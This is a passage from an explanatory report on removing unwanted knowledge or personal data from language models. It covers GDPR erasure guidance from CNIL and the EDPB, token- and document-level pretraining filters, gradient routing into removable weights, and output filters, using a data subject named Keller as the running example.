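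The right to erasure has limits, and CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost of measures such as retraining. The earlier version of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), gives developers one month to respond, extendable by two months for complex or numerous requests. It also allows them to retrain periodically to cover several requests at once. Under the EDPB's opinion, authorities may order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase part of the dataset or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

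CNIL's guidance is one national authority's view, and others may apply the law differently. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), adopted in February, reviews how organizations handle erasure requests in general. The EDPB plans further guidance.

### When no adequate forget set exists

A developer that can't build a good forget set has three other options.

| Measure | What the developer needs | Main cost | Main weakness |
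|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | A way to recognize the unwanted topic | A new training run and some lost useful text | The model learns from anything the filter misses |
| Confining the topic to removable weights | Labels for a good share of the topic's examples | Special training, usually from scratch | The developer must choose the topic in advance |
| Filtering the output | A rule for what to block | Checks on every answer | The knowledge stays in the model |

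### Filtering data before training

Filtering keeps unwanted text out of training, which leaves less unwanted knowledge to suppress later. *Deep Ignorance* used a series of rules and classifiers to remove documents related to biological threats. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the target documents with 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it removed over 8% of the training data.

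Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can reduce this waste. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge and found that it reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, learning the removed subject took 7,000 times as much computation after filtering. They also found that filtering can still work despite labelling errors if the model trains for long enough.

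Filtering can't help with a model that already exists. It also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt.

### Confining a topic to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which weights learn from which examples. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they did the following:

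1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights.
3. For a sample of articles labelled as other subjects, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
4. All other articles, including any biology that the labels missed, could update every weight.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

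The method tolerates missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights specialize in a topic, unlabelled examples of that topic mostly update those weights too. Deleting the weights removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled examples.

To measure what escapes, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text had no label, about 144 million tokens. The final model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

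$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

In the largest model used for this test, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. A data filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Spanish is an easy case, however, because it is simple to tell from English.

On Wikipedia, the method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Retraining the model to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. But the Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP test, so these results measure how well it predicts biology text, not whether it can answer dangerous questions.

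In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. When they labelled only half the training data, the model with its modules removed predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. With data filtering, the figure was 85%. A lower figure means more complete removal, so the modules worked better than filtering, but removal was still far from complete.

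With full labels, their method performed about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. One training run could also serve users with different permissions, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each combination of subjects. They haven't tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation.

Missing labels may do more harm when they follow a pattern. If nobody labels any documents about one virus, the reserved weights may absorb those documents less well than they would a random sample of virology papers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the monitor that flags bad behaviour systematically misses some of it. It also adds the removable weights to already trained models of up to 32 billion parameters. This could avoid training from scratch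 when the unwanted behaviour comes from later fine-tuning, but it wouldn't isolate facts the model had already learned.

None of these methods suits a request like Keller's, because a developer can't reserve weights for her before knowing that she will ask.

### Filtering the output

An output filter checks a model's answers and blocks those that contain unwanted material. It needs no retraining and can work soon after a request arrives. The EDPB's opinion lists output filters among the measures that can reduce privacy risks. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, CNIL expects developers to use robust filters or other measures when retraining would be disproportionate.

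A filter that blocks every answer naming Maria Keller would cover many facts she forgot to list. But it would also block answers about other people with her name, and could miss a request for the phone number of her club's treasurer if the answer contained only the number. The developer would also have to keep a list of people who had asked to be forgotten. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over blacklists of names. A rule against giving out private phone numbers would protect Keller without naming her, but wouldn't cover her former employer.

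Determined users can get around output filters, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without one.
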